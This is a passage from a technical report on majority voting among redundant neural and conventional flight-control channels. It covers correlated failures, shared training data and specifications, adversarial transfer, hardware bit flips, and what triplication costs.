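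Neither source of β was made for trained networks. The oil and gas figures reflect factors such as corrosion, climate and maintenance, and Govardhan Rao lists artificial intelligence among the technologies that the IEC 61508 method does not address. A β of 0.1 might be reasonable for the computers that run three networks, but it does not cover the networks' own errors. If the channels run copies of one network, all three make the same errors, so β for those errors is 1. Suppose the network errs with probability 0.01, each computer fails with probability 0.001, and β for the computers is 0.1. The vote then fails with probability 0.0101, compared with 0.011 for a single channel, because it removes most of the computer failures but none of the network's errors.

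For three differently trained networks, β lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and no table gives its value.

### Inputs that are hard for every channel

Channels whose developers never communicate can still fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. This is the central idea of Eckhardt and Lee's *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). They doubted that a single correlation number could describe how programs fail together, since the chance of a joint failure probably varies with the input.

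Their model starts from all the programs that developers might write for a given specification. For an input *x*, the difficulty θ(*x*) is the fraction of those programs that fail on it. Developing a channel amounts to drawing one program from this population at random. For neural control, the population could be all the networks that a training procedure might produce from different random starting weights.

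If two channels are separate draws, both fail on a given input with probability θ(*x*)². On that input, one channel's failure reveals nothing about the other's. But the next input is unknown, so the probability of a joint failure is the average of θ² over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. With E for this average and Var for the variance, which measures how much θ varies between inputs,

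E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the result for channels that fail independently. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. If some inputs are harder than others, separately developed channels therefore fail together more often than independent ones would.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. Both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, not 0.25, although neither coin affects the other. A tail on the first coin makes it more likely that the 0.6 condition holds, which makes a tail on the second coin more likely too.

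For a 2oo3 vote, the failure probability is the average of 3θ² − 2θ³. Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, perhaps because of ice, and that each channel fails with probability 0.5 on those inputs and 0.005 on the rest.

| Inputs | Share of inputs | One channel fails | The vote fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Others | 99% | 0.005 | 0.000075 |
| All | 100% | 0.00995 | 0.0051 |

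If the channels were independent and had the same average failure probability, the vote would fail with a probability of about 0.0003, so the usual formula underestimates the vote's failure probability by a factor of 17. The vote fails only about half as often as a single channel. It works very well on ordinary inputs, but more than 98 percent of its failures occur on hard inputs, where it does not help. If one channel has failed, the probability that a second fails on the same input is about 25 percent, compared with 1 percent for independent channels.

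Adding channels does not help with these hard inputs, since a majority of five or seven still fails half the time. Where θ exceeds 0.5, a vote is more likely to fail than a single program. At θ = 0.7, for example, a 2oo3 vote fails with probability 0.784. Littlewood and colleagues calculate how often two programs both fail in an example with five possible inputs, two of which have difficulties of 0.6 and 0.7. A 2oo3 vote with the same numbers would fail with probability 0.0063, compared with 0.0058 for a single program. Eckhardt and Lee proved that a vote cannot be less reliable than a single program, on average, if no input has a difficulty above 0.5.

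Voting can be much less reliable than it would be if programs failed independently, even when the hardest inputs make only a small fraction of programs fail. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, no input made more than 10 percent of the programs fail, and a single program failed with probability 0.0002. Bringing the vote's failure probability below 10⁻⁹ took 17 programs, whereas five would have been enough if failures were independent.

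Tests of real programs have supported the basic prediction that programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. For instance, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports 429 test cases on which at least two of 48 AI-written programs failed, compared with about 115 expected under independence.

The model describes averages over all the channels that a team might have built, so the three it actually built may be more or less reliable than the model predicts. Littlewood and colleagues report that in Knight and Leveson's experiment, the average 2oo3 combination was ten times as reliable as the average program, but some combinations were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

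### Channels developed by different methods

A neural and a conventional channel may find different inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case by giving each development method its own difficulty function. If method A has difficulty θ_A and method B has θ_B, one channel of each kind fail together with probability

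E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Unlike the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's model, it can also be negative, in which case the channels fail together less often than independent channels would.

Suppose networks have trouble with ice, which makes up 1 percent of inputs, and conventional control laws have trouble with a different 1 percent. As before, a channel fails with probability 0.5 on its hard inputs and 0.005 on all others. The probability that a network and a conventional law fail together is then 0.000075, compared with 0.0025 for two networks and 0.0001 for two channels that fail independently.

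A 2oo3 vote needs a third channel, and much of the benefit depends on what kind of channel it is. If the third channel uses a third method, the table assumes that this method has trouble with a different 1 percent of inputs.

| Channels | The vote fails |
|---|---|
| Three from one method | 0.0051 |
| Two from one method and one from another | 0.0026 |
| One from each of three methods | 0.0002 |
| Three independent channels, for comparison | 0.0003 |

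Replacing one of three networks with a conventional law only halves the failure probability. In ice, the two remaining networks fail together a quarter of the time and outvote the conventional law even when it is right. Using two separately written conventional laws and one network gives the same failure probability, because the same inputs are difficult for both laws. The vote fails less often than it would with independent failures only if the three methods have different weaknesses.

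Building the channels with different methods can even make the vote fail more often than three copies of one channel would, as Littlewood and colleagues warn. Suppose ice, heavy rain and darkness each make up 1 percent of inputs and never coincide. Channel A always fails in ice and rain, B in rain and darkness, and C in darkness and ice. Each channel fails on 2 percent of inputs, but two channels fail in each condition, so the vote fails on 3 percent. Three copies of channel A would fail on only 2 percent. The same diversity would help a system that needs only one correct channel. If the channels were obstacle detectors and a train braked whenever any of them reported an obstacle, they would never miss one, because at least one channel is right in each condition.

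Littlewood and colleagues also point out that a different but less reliable second method may fail so often on the inputs that are hard for the first method that building both channels with the first method would have been safer.

There is little evidence of negative covariance. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two sets of experimental programs and found it positive in one and negative in the other. The negative result came from a rather contrived experiment with planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. A neural network and a conventional control law could plausibly have different weaknesses, with the network performing poorly in ice and the conventional law in gusts, but both could still perform poorly in a third condition that nobody has considered.

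Estimating θ for an input requires many separately developed channels. Littlewood and colleagues considered this unrealistic for conventional programs because each channel would need its own programming team. It is more practical for neural networks, since training a hundred small networks from different starting weights can take little compute. The fraction that fail on a test input estimates θ for that input and training procedure. However, the estimates cover only the inputs in the test set. If the set contains no flights with ice, testing would not reveal whether all hundred networks fail on such flights.

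## Failures shared through training data, specifications and design

Three teams can build their channels without communicating and still introduce the same error, because they start from much of the same material. The difficulty model above describes the effect: some inputs are hard for every channel. The shared material that causes this differs between written programs and trained networks.

### Where a shared error comes from

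The specification is what channels most often share. If it gives the height at which the aircraft's nose should rise but not whether that height is measured from the runway or from sea level, several teams may make the same wrong assumption.

Many separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, analysed thousands of human-written programs for a task that gives two numbers, *i* and *j*, and asks for the longest sequence that a simple rule produces from any number between them. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, about 43 percent of the programs failed. The tests cover every *i* from 1 to 100 and every *j* from 1 to 50, and *i* is larger than *j* in 3,725 of them. Thousands of programmers probably each assumed that the smaller number would come first.

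Neural channels can also share training data and its gaps, such as the missing flights with ice on the wings in the earlier examples. The labels, the answers that training treats as correct, can be wrong too. If the elevator's position sensor read half a degree high during the recordings, every network learns to command half a degree too much.

Developers often start with a network that someone else has trained on millions of general images and adjust it to their own task. If that pretrained network discards faint lights in fog, three networks built on it may all miss the runway lights. Networks that learn by trial and error depend on a simulator and on a reward, the score that training tries to raise. If the simulated elevator responds immediately but the real one takes a tenth of a second, all the networks may learn corrections that are too abrupt. A reward that ignores the load on the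 tail can have a similar effect.

A network and a conventional controller are most closely linked when the network is trained to imitate the controller it is meant to check. If the control law has the wrong sign at low speed with the flaps extended, a network trained on its commands will learn the same error, so agreement between the two is not evidence that either is right. Where they differ, the network has more likely failed to imitate the law than improved on it. The network can still replace a channel with a burnt-out part.

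### Knight and Leveson's experiment and its repetition

Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment tested whether separate development is enough to make failures independent. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification, without communicating. The program uses radar positions to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each version had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later work by the same team traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometric calculations.

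Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs. They used the original specification and combined five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, 48 of which produced a program that passed the 200 tests. They then ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of the 241 output bits differed from a reference program's output.

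At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115.36 expected if the programs had failed independently. The expected number is high mainly because one poor program failed 10,469 times, and its failures would often have coincided with others by chance. Among the 13 Pascal programs, at least two failed together on 419 inputs, compared with 2.70 expected.

Most of these failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the specification's 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13, so a program with this mistake would report that they do not fit inside a circle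 of radius 6.

A smaller group of failures involved the specification, which left unclear whether programs should measure an angle directly or through its complement to a full turn. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they gave different results near a threshold because of the number-comparison function that every agent received. Knight and Leveson had supplied this function to reduce rounding differences.

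Changing the programming language or the agent system did little to prevent joint failures. Among pairs in which each program failed at least once, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 81 of the 146 pairs written in different languages and in 87 of the 158 pairs from different agent systems.

### Why the vote still helped

Ron and colleagues also tested all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, counting a group as failing when at least two members failed. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group.

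A two-out-of-three vote can be useful even when failures are correlated, meaning that the programs fail together more often than they would by chance. The vote still helps when only one program fails, because the other two outvote it.

The published totals make it possible to separate these effects. They fit a simple pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs, two others fail together on 10 more, and no other failures coincide. Of the 17,296 groups, 5,406 contain at least two of the 18, and 46 contain both of the other two. The remaining 11,844 groups never fail, which is exactly the number Ron and colleagues report. The average also matches:

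(5,406 × 419 + 46 × 10)/17,296 = 130.99

On this reading, about 230 of the average program's 387 failures were on inputs where no other program failed, and voting removed all of them. The other 157 were on inputs where at least one other program also failed, and voting reduced them only to 131. On those shared inputs, 37.5 percent of the programs and 31 percent of the groups failed.

Most of the benefit came from outvoting the one poor program. Without that program, the same pattern gives an average of 173 failures for a single program and 123 for a group, so voting would have reduced failures by less than a third.

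Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, so the median number of failures was zero even before voting. Voting raised the share with no failures from 56 to 68 percent and cut the worst result from 10,469 failures to 419. It therefore protects a buyer who cannot tell a good program from a bad one, but a buyer who already has a faultless program would introduce 419 failures by adding two of the 18 flawed ones.

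### How much of the possible gain a vote delivers

An average can improve because the programs are good or because their failures differ. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, separated the two with a measure they call redundancy effectiveness. For each group of programs, they calculated three numbers:

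1. *r*, the average reliability of the members, where a program counts as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test.
2. *v*, the reliability of their majority vote.
3. *u*, the reliability the vote would have if the members failed independently, given how many tests each one fails.

Redundancy effectiveness is then

(*v* − *r*)/(*u* − *r*)

If the members average 0.88, the vote reaches 0.90, and a vote of independent members would reach 0.93, then the effectiveness is 0.02/0.05, or 0.4. A value of 1 means that the vote achieved the whole gain available under independence. The calculation of *u* assumes that all tests are equally hard, so uneven difficulty lowers the result.

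The researchers applied the measure to programs that twelve language models wrote for 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among three programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.90, with an effectiveness of 0.43. Voting among five raised it to 0.91, with an effectiveness of 0.44, so the two extra programs hardly changed the share of the gain that the vote delivered.

| Choice | Effectiveness when all three programs share it | Effectiveness when at least two differ |
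|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompting strategy | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most, and changing the wording of the instructions made almost no difference. But the best combination of two models reached a reliability of 0.97, while the strongest model alone reached 0.98. As with Ron's programs, a team that can identify its best version may do better without a vote.

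Failures were more strongly correlated on extreme inputs, such as the largest size a problem allowed. Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 flawed programs by hand and found that programs with the same mistake could produce different test results, so a test suite can make programs look more diverse than they are. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same error of judging a grid by its overall dimensions and ignoring where the values lay. Contest problems have clear specifications, so the results provide little evidence about errors caused by ambiguous ones.

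### How often neural networks make the same mistake

The programs in these experiments were ordinary code, though language models wrote some of them. A neural channel instead calculates its output with a trained network. The available measurements come from networks that recognise images or process text, none of which controlled a machine.

*Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, an early study, tested two networks that read handwritten digits. They had the same design but stored their numbers with different precision. One misread 42 of 10,000 images and the other 39, and both gave the same wrong digit on 24 images. If the failures were independent, fewer than one shared error would be expected. Two other networks, trained on separate halves of the data, together read 99.57 percent of the digits correctly, about the same as one network trained on all the data.

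Later studies often correct for chance, because two accurate networks agree most of the time anyway. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of unfamiliar images, uses a measure called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here two networks agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each is right 90 percent of the time. Independent networks would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of the images. If they agree on 90 percent, κ is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, and both are wrong on 5 percent of the images, compared with 1 percent for independent networks.

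Running the same network again adds little, even when its output is partly random. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) gave six models that process both images and text the same path-following task three times. Agreement between runs of the same model ranged from κ = 0.64 to 0.96. When two runs both failed on an image, they produced the same wrong sequence of colours in 42 to 74 percent of cases, although a great many wrong sequences were possible.

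Training again from a different random seed helps only a little more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared language models that judge the quality of other models' answers. Two judges that came from the same base model and the same training procedure, but with different seeds, had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. The average between different models was 0.24. For two channels that each fail with probability *p* and have an error correlation ρ, the probability that both fail is

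*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

Two independent channels that each fail with probability *p* = 0.01 would fail together with probability 0.0001. A correlation of 0.37, as between different seeds, raises this to 0.0038, and a correlation of 0.24, as between different models, raises it to 0.0025. Using different models is therefore better than using different seeds, but the two joint failure rates are much closer to each other than to the rate for independent channels. A group of similar judges can also decide the majority vote. In one data set, the majority was wrong on 319 items, and removing one correlated group corrected 150 of them.

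The clearest comparison of architectures is in Nagao and Machida's *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026). They ran seven neural object detectors on images from a driving simulator and recorded missed objects and false detections. The table shows three of the 21 pairs. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the highest joint error rate possible if the two detectors' errors were independent.

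| Pair of detectors | Both wrong | At least one wrong | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, from one family | 14.5% | 23.2% | At most 3.6% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 27.5% | At most 3.4% |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 32.2% | At most 3.9% |

Choosing unlike designs halved the joint errors, but they were still nearly twice as common as they would be if the networks failed independently. The pair with the most joint errors, 15.8 percent, was SSD and YOLOv5n, even though they belong to different families.

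Nagao and Machida also compared using several models with using several camera views. When five models processed the same camera image, all five were wrong on 4.4 percent of the detections. When one model processed images from five cameras, all five outputs were wrong on 9.7 percent. The comparison is biased towards using several models, because the researchers scored every camera on the objects visible from the centre one.

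Fewer joint errors did not guarantee a more accurate vote. A majority vote among YOLOv8n, RT-DETR and RetinaNet scored 0.560 on a standard accuracy measure where 1 is perfect, while RetinaNet alone scored 0.588.

Models from different developers can also make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions with three wrong options on which two models had both failed. Random choices among the wrong options would match a third of the time, but 97.5 percent of the model pairs matched more often. A shared developer or architecture increased the agreement, as did higher accuracy. Nogueira and colleagues found instead that stronger models failed on more distinct sets of tests, but they measured whether models fail together, not whether they give the same wrong answer when they do. Matching wrong answers are the bigger problem for a voter, because it cannot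 distinguish them from a correct majority.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports much higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests overlapping training data as one explanation. But when an unlikely event happens, even good forecasters who reason separately err in the same direction, so part of the correlation comes from the questions.

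Across these studies, changing the whole model reduced shared errors more than changing the seed, the numerical precision or the prompt. The benefit of separate training data is less certain. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found strongly correlated errors between two neural networks trained on the same housing data, and between two methods based on decision trees. Models from different companies usually differ in both data and design, so comparing them cannot show which difference helped.

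### Inputs crafted to mislead several networks

An attacker can look for an error that several networks share. A small change to an image, often invisible to a person, can make a network give a wrong answer, and the same changed image often misleads other networks the attacker has never seen.

A simplified calculation shows why. Small changes to the pixel values change a network's score for the right answer by roughly a weighted sum of those changes. The attacker moves every value up or down by the same small amount ε, whichever lowers the score. If there are *n* values and their weights all have size *w*, the score falls by *nw*ε, which is 0.9 for 3,000 values, *w* = 0.01 and ε = 0.03. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only √*n* × *w*ε, or about 0.016.

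A second network has different weights. If 60 percent of them have the same sign as the first network's, the attack lowers the second network's score by (0.6 − 0.4) × 0.9 = 0.18, eleven times the typical effect of random changes. The signs tend to match because networks trained on similar data learn to use some of the same faint patterns. An attacker can therefore train a substitute network on similar data, craft an image that fools it, and have a fair chance of misleading two of three channels.

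In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) tested how well different voting rules cope with such images. They trained three networks of different design on the same traffic signs. In weighted soft voting, each network gives a probability for every possible sign. The voter multiplies these by the network's weight, adds up the results for each sign across the networks and chooses the sign with the highest total. Networks that had made more dangerous mistakes on a separate set of images received lower weights. For example, reading a limit of 30 as 80 counted as severe, while confusing two warning signs might not count at all.

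The table gives results for about 6,300 normal images and for a strong attack that altered each image in ten small steps.

| Voting rule | Accuracy, normal | Severe errors, normal | Accuracy, attacked | Severe errors, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 97.89% | 16 | 61.74% | 338 |
| Soft voting without weights | 98.34% | 15 | 61.85% | 66 |
| Weighted soft voting | 98.35% | 14 | 62.20% | 48 |

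Weighted soft voting made errors less severe but hardly less frequent. Every rule still misclassified more than a third of the attacked signs. Most of the reduction in severe errors came from using probabilities, and the weights added a little more. The results understate how well majority voting can do, because Gao and colleagues used the weakest network's answer whenever all three disagreed.

It is harder to judge whether voting was better than the best network alone. Under attack, that network scored 55.47 percent, below all three voting rules, but the gap may not come from voting because the single network and the voting systems probably faced different altered images. The study also tested a simpler weighted vote, in which the best network had a weight of 0.573 and therefore always prevailed. This vote matched the network's results exactly on normal images and should also have matched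 them on the same altered images, but it scored 60.74 percent under attack.

### What a conventional channel removes

A conventional control law has no training data, labels or pretrained network, so it cannot share errors from those sources with a neural network unless engineers tuned it on the same recordings. If it does not use the camera, changes to the camera image cannot affect it either, but it can still share other causes of failure with the neural network.

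| Shared cause | Does a conventional law avoid it? |
|---|---|
| Training data and labels | Yes, if engineers did not tune the law on the same recordings |
| Pretrained network | Yes |
| Reward | Partly, since the requirements for the law may leave out the same thing |
| Simulator | Partly, since engineers may design and test the law with the same model of the aircraft |
| Specification | No |
| Imitation of the law by the network | No, because the law is the source of the error |

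No experiment has measured how often a neural controller and a conventional one fail together in a 2oo3 vote. The nearest evidence comes from Almeida and colleagues, who paired human-written programs with programs written by language models. A pair failed only if both programs failed. For groups of programs with the same average failure probability, the table shows the failure probability of a single program divided by that of a pair. The second task is to decide whether one number divides the factorial of another.

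| Pair | Sequence task, failure probability 10⁻⁴ | Factorial task, failure probability 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Two human-written | 168 | 212 |
| Two model-written | 3,345 | 119 |
| One of each | 6,342 | 407 |
| Independent failures, for comparison | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Mixed pairs did best on both tasks. In some groups of programs, they failed together less often than independent programs would, a rare case of the negative correlation that Littlewood and Miller's model allows. On the sequence task, commercial models failed only about 2.5 percent of the time on the 3,725 tests that many people's programs failed. But models that anyone can download and run did poorly on the same tests, so programs by different kinds of author can still share errors. On the factorial task, the failures of mixed pairs were still far from independent.

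These figures overstate the benefit of a 2oo3 vote, which needs two correct channels. They describe pairs in which one correct program is enough, as when a train brakes if either of two detectors reports an obstacle. Almeida and colleagues also warn that estimates at such low failure probabilities can depend on a single remaining fault. Both kinds of program also ran as conventional code rather than as neural networks.

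*LAION-C* provides another indirect comparison, between networks and people, with κ ranging from 0.15 to 0.45. Their mistakes differed considerably but still coincided more often than expected by chance, although people and networks have very little design in common.

The layout determines how much of this difference reaches the actuators. Suppose each channel fails with probability 0.01. An error in the channels' shared specification accounts for 0.002 of this. If the networks were trained on the same data, errors from that data account for another 0.003. The remaining failures are independent between channels.

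| Channels | The vote fails |
|---|---|
| Three networks trained on the same data | 0.0051 |
| Two such networks and a conventional law | 0.0051 |
| One network, one conventional law and one channel built by a third method | 0.0022 |

Replacing one of the three networks with a conventional control law has no visible effect here, because the other two networks still form a majority. In the last row, no two channels share training data, and nearly all the failures that remain come from the specification. Two conventional laws would also outvote a single network's training errors, but they could share a design error.

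Voting cannot correct a specification error that all the channels share. To find one, a second team can derive the requirements again from the hazards, or engineers can compare the channels with flight measurements not used in development. Testing all the channels against one set of expected results is not enough, as the Shuttle's developers found when the primary and backup software matched closely and both were wrong. A Simplex monitor avoids part of the problem because it checks whether the backup can still recover the aircraft, rather than whether the channels agree. However, its limits come from a model of the aircraft. If the networks were trained in a simulator built on the same model, an error in that model can make both the networks and the monitor wrong.

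## Failures shared through sensors, processors and the voter

A 2-out-of-3 vote works best against a fault that stays inside one channel's hardware. If the processor in channel C fails, or radiation flips a bit in its memory, A and B still agree and the aircraft keeps flying. This applies to both neural and conventional channels. The vote gives no protection when the broken part serves all three channels, as a single camera, power supply or voter would.

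### What a flipped bit does to a network

The damage depends on which bit flips. Suppose a network stores each weight as an 8-bit whole number of hundredths, so 0.05 is stored as 5, or 00000101 in binary. Flipping the last bit changes the weight to 0.04, but flipping the first bit changes it to −1.23, because the first bit counts for −128 in the usual format. If the weight multiplies a value of 4 in the last layer, flipping the first bit changes its contribution to the elevator angle from 0.2 to −4.92 degrees.

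Many bit flips have no visible effect because later layers absorb them, but a single flip can change the network's output. In *ESupNNet*, Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026) flipped a random bit in a random parameter of a network that read handwritten digits with 99 percent accuracy, and the network then read a 5 as a 7.

A flipped weight stays wrong in every cycle until the computer reloads it. A flipped activation, one of the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer, usually lasts one cycle, because the network recalculates it from the next input. The error can still spread widely within that cycle. Many networks rescale all the values in a layer by their typical size, so one huge value shrinks the rest. *CREATE* (2026) reports that, in tests on embodied AI systems, bit errors skewed the neural planner's rescaled values much more than the neural controller's.

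A flipped bit in an instruction or loop counter can make the processor skip part of the calculation. In *Safe-NEureka*, Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 faults in the unprotected control logic of a neural accelerator, a chip designed to run neural networks. When a fault had an effect, the chip usually delivered a wrong result instead of freezing.

Hardware faults can also produce values that the monitor misses. In the graphics-chip faults simulated for *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), most bit-flip errors changed several bits at once, and other faults turned values into zero, infinity or "not a number", a marker for an undefined result. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with this marker is false. The comparison monitor described earlier adds to a channel's count when a difference exceeds the threshold, so the count would never rise for a channel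 that outputs the marker. The software has to check for the marker before voting.

### A neural accelerator in a proton beam

A watchdog timer can miss a wrong output. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an unprotected accelerator board classified images in blocks of 100 while in a proton beam. In one block, the first 61 answers were right and the next 39 were all "bird", although none of the test images showed a bird. The answers kept arriving about every 23 milliseconds. The system log, a limited memory test and the power readings all looked normal, and the observation ended only when the board reloaded the accelerator on schedule.

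In a control loop, that would have caused about 0.9 seconds of wrong commands. Two healthy copies on other boards would have outvoted those commands from the first cycle.

The beam also stopped the workload seven times, and recovery ranged from restarting a program to switching the power off and on. All nine events occurred with a wide beam that covered the memory chip and surrounding circuits as well as the processor. Memon and colleagues do not attribute the events to the memory, because the order of the runs and the radiation dose also differed between the wide and narrow beams.

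### What triplication costs

Engineers can also put the three copies and the vote inside a chip, an approach called triplication. Full triplication copies everything, and selective triplication copies only the parts whose failure matters most.

In *Assessing Triple Modular Redundancy for Wide-Link, Low-Latency NoC Routers*, Wu, Rogenmoser and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in the router that carries data between the parts of an AI chip. In the unprotected router, 20 percent of single bit flips in storage caused a failure. The table shows three ways to triplicate the router and how much area and power each adds to a whole tile, a block of the chip that contains processors, memory and a router.

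| What the designers triplicated | Failures after one fault | Failures after two faults at different times | Added area | Added power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole router, with a vote at the destination | None | Frequent, when the faults hit different copies | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| Storage only | Up to 0.3% | Fewer than 10 in 1.6 million | 6.6% | 3.8% |
| Storage and logic, with internal votes | None | Fewer than 10 in 1.6 million | 16.8% | 15.2% |

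Full triplication made the router alone seven times larger and roughly halved its maximum clock speed, from 2.6 to 1.33 gigahertz. The tile needed only 1 gigahertz, so the slower router did not reduce the tile's speed.

The first row matters most for flight control, because three flight computers that vote only on their outputs have the same weakness. The vote hides the first fault without repairing it. A channel with a flipped weight may agree with the others for hours, like the channel stuck at zero described earlier, and a second flip may damage another channel during that time. The computers therefore need to check their stored weights regularly and reload any that have changed.

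Tedeschi and colleagues saved area by duplicating the arithmetic and triplicating only the small controller. The two halves of the accelerator do the same work slightly apart in time, and the chip repeats the calculation if their results differ. The share of injected faults that caused wrong results fell from 6.5–7.6 percent to 0.20–0.25 percent. The accelerator grew by 15 percent, but each task took 70 to 90 percent longer and used 88 to 123 percent more energy. An earlier design in their comparison, which runs three complete accelerators on the same task, used about three times the energy of a single accelerator.

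*Oobleck* (2025) points out that repeating a calculation does not help if part of the chip is permanently broken. A separate channel still protects against this. In *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018) found that accuracy dropped significantly at permanent fault rates as low as 0.006 percent.

Selective protection adds little overhead when the critical parts are small. *SANAI* (2026) describes finding these parts by flipping bits in one layer at a time and measuring the loss of accuracy. In every network tested, a few early or narrow layers were fragile but held few of the weights. Krcma, Kotasek and Lojda likewise found in *Triple Modular Redundancy Used in Field Programmable Neural Networks* that the control units took up about 1 percent of the logic, although their failure could stop the whole network. But in the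 small matrix-multiplication engine of *RedMulE-FT* (2025), protecting the data added 2.3 percent to the area, and protecting the control signals as well brought the total increase to 25.2 percent, because control made up much of the engine.

An option that uses fewer resources is a small second network that checks the first one's output scores for unusual patterns. Cano-Páez and colleagues report that theirs detected single parameter errors with over 90 percent accuracy. They trained it only on inputs that the undamaged first network classified correctly, so it learned to recognise damage to that network, not mistakes in the first network's training.

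Most of this evidence comes from simulation. The survey *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025) found that only 15 of 47 papers discussed radiation. Only one research group had combined triplication with regular rewriting of the chip's configuration, tested the result in a beam and reported a failure rate.

### Why three copies repeat every training error

As explained earlier, copies of one network share its training errors, and hardware protection does not change this. If the undamaged network calculates the angle *f*(*x*) for input *x*, and a hardware fault adds an error *e* in one channel, the outputs are

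*f*(*x*) + *e*, *f*(*x*), *f*(*x*)

The median is *f*(*x*) however large *e* is, even when *f*(*x*) is the wrong angle for ice.

### Parts that serve all three channels

Even differently trained networks can fail together if they depend on the same equipment. Each countermeasure in the table leaves some way for the channels to fail together or creates a new problem.

| Shared part | Countermeasure | Limit |
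|---|---|---|
| Camera or air-data source | Separate sensors, preferably of different kinds | Fog or ice can affect several at once |
| Accelerator model | Chips from different designers | The same network may give slightly different outputs on each |
| Compiler or numerical library | A different one for each channel | Different rounding rules out bit-for-bit comparison |
| Power supply | Separate supplies and batteries | Lightning can reach all of them |
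| Cooling | Separate cooling, and computers with different temperature limits | A fire can overheat the whole bay |
| Clock | A separate clock for each channel | The channels still have to synchronise, and a fault can spread that way |
| Memory | Separate memories with error-correcting codes | The codes repair only a few flipped bits and accept a wrong file that arrives intact |
| Software update | Update one channel at a time | Old and new versions may disagree |

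Physical separation also matters inside a chip. Wu and colleagues gave the three copies independent clock and reset signals, because a glitch in a shared signal could defeat the vote. They also kept the copies a minimum distance apart so that a single particle would be unlikely to hit two of them.

If all three channels use the same compiler, one compiler bug affects them all, but using different accelerators and compilers rules out the tight comparison recommended earlier for copies of one network. One compromise is to put two identical computers in each channel, six in total, and compare each pair exactly, while using different hardware and software from one channel to the next.

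In a staged update, engineers install the new network in one channel at a time. The two old channels outvote the first updated channel, so engineers can record its disagreements at little risk. Once they update a second channel, the new networks have the majority, and any error they share reaches the actuators.

### One sensor or three

Three networks that read the same camera cannot outvote a dirty lens. Suppose a sensor fails with probability *s* = 0.001 during a flight and each network fails with probability *m* = 0.01, all independently. With one sensor, the system fails if the sensor fails, or if it works and at least two networks fail:

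*s* + (1 − *s*)(3*m*² − 2*m*³) = 0.0013

If each network has its own sensor, a channel fails when its sensor or its network fails, with probability *s* + *m* − *sm*, or about 0.011. The usual 2oo3 formula then gives a system failure probability of 0.00036.

| Arrangement | The system fails |
|---|---|
| One sensor feeds three networks | 0.0013 |
| Three sensors each feed one network | 0.00036 |
| The median of three sensors feeds three networks | 0.00030 |

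The last arrangement does best because it still works when a sensor fails in one channel and a network fails in another. It suits readings such as airspeed or altitude, but not camera images, because images taken from different positions do not line up and a median of their pixels would blur the scene. The calculation leaves out failures of the component that takes the median.

Separate sensors of the same kind can still fail together. If half of each sensor's failures come from fog that disables all three, the second arrangement fails with probability 0.0008, more than twice as often as before. A radar might work in the fog, but it supplies different information from a camera, so the channels will disagree more often when nothing is wrong.

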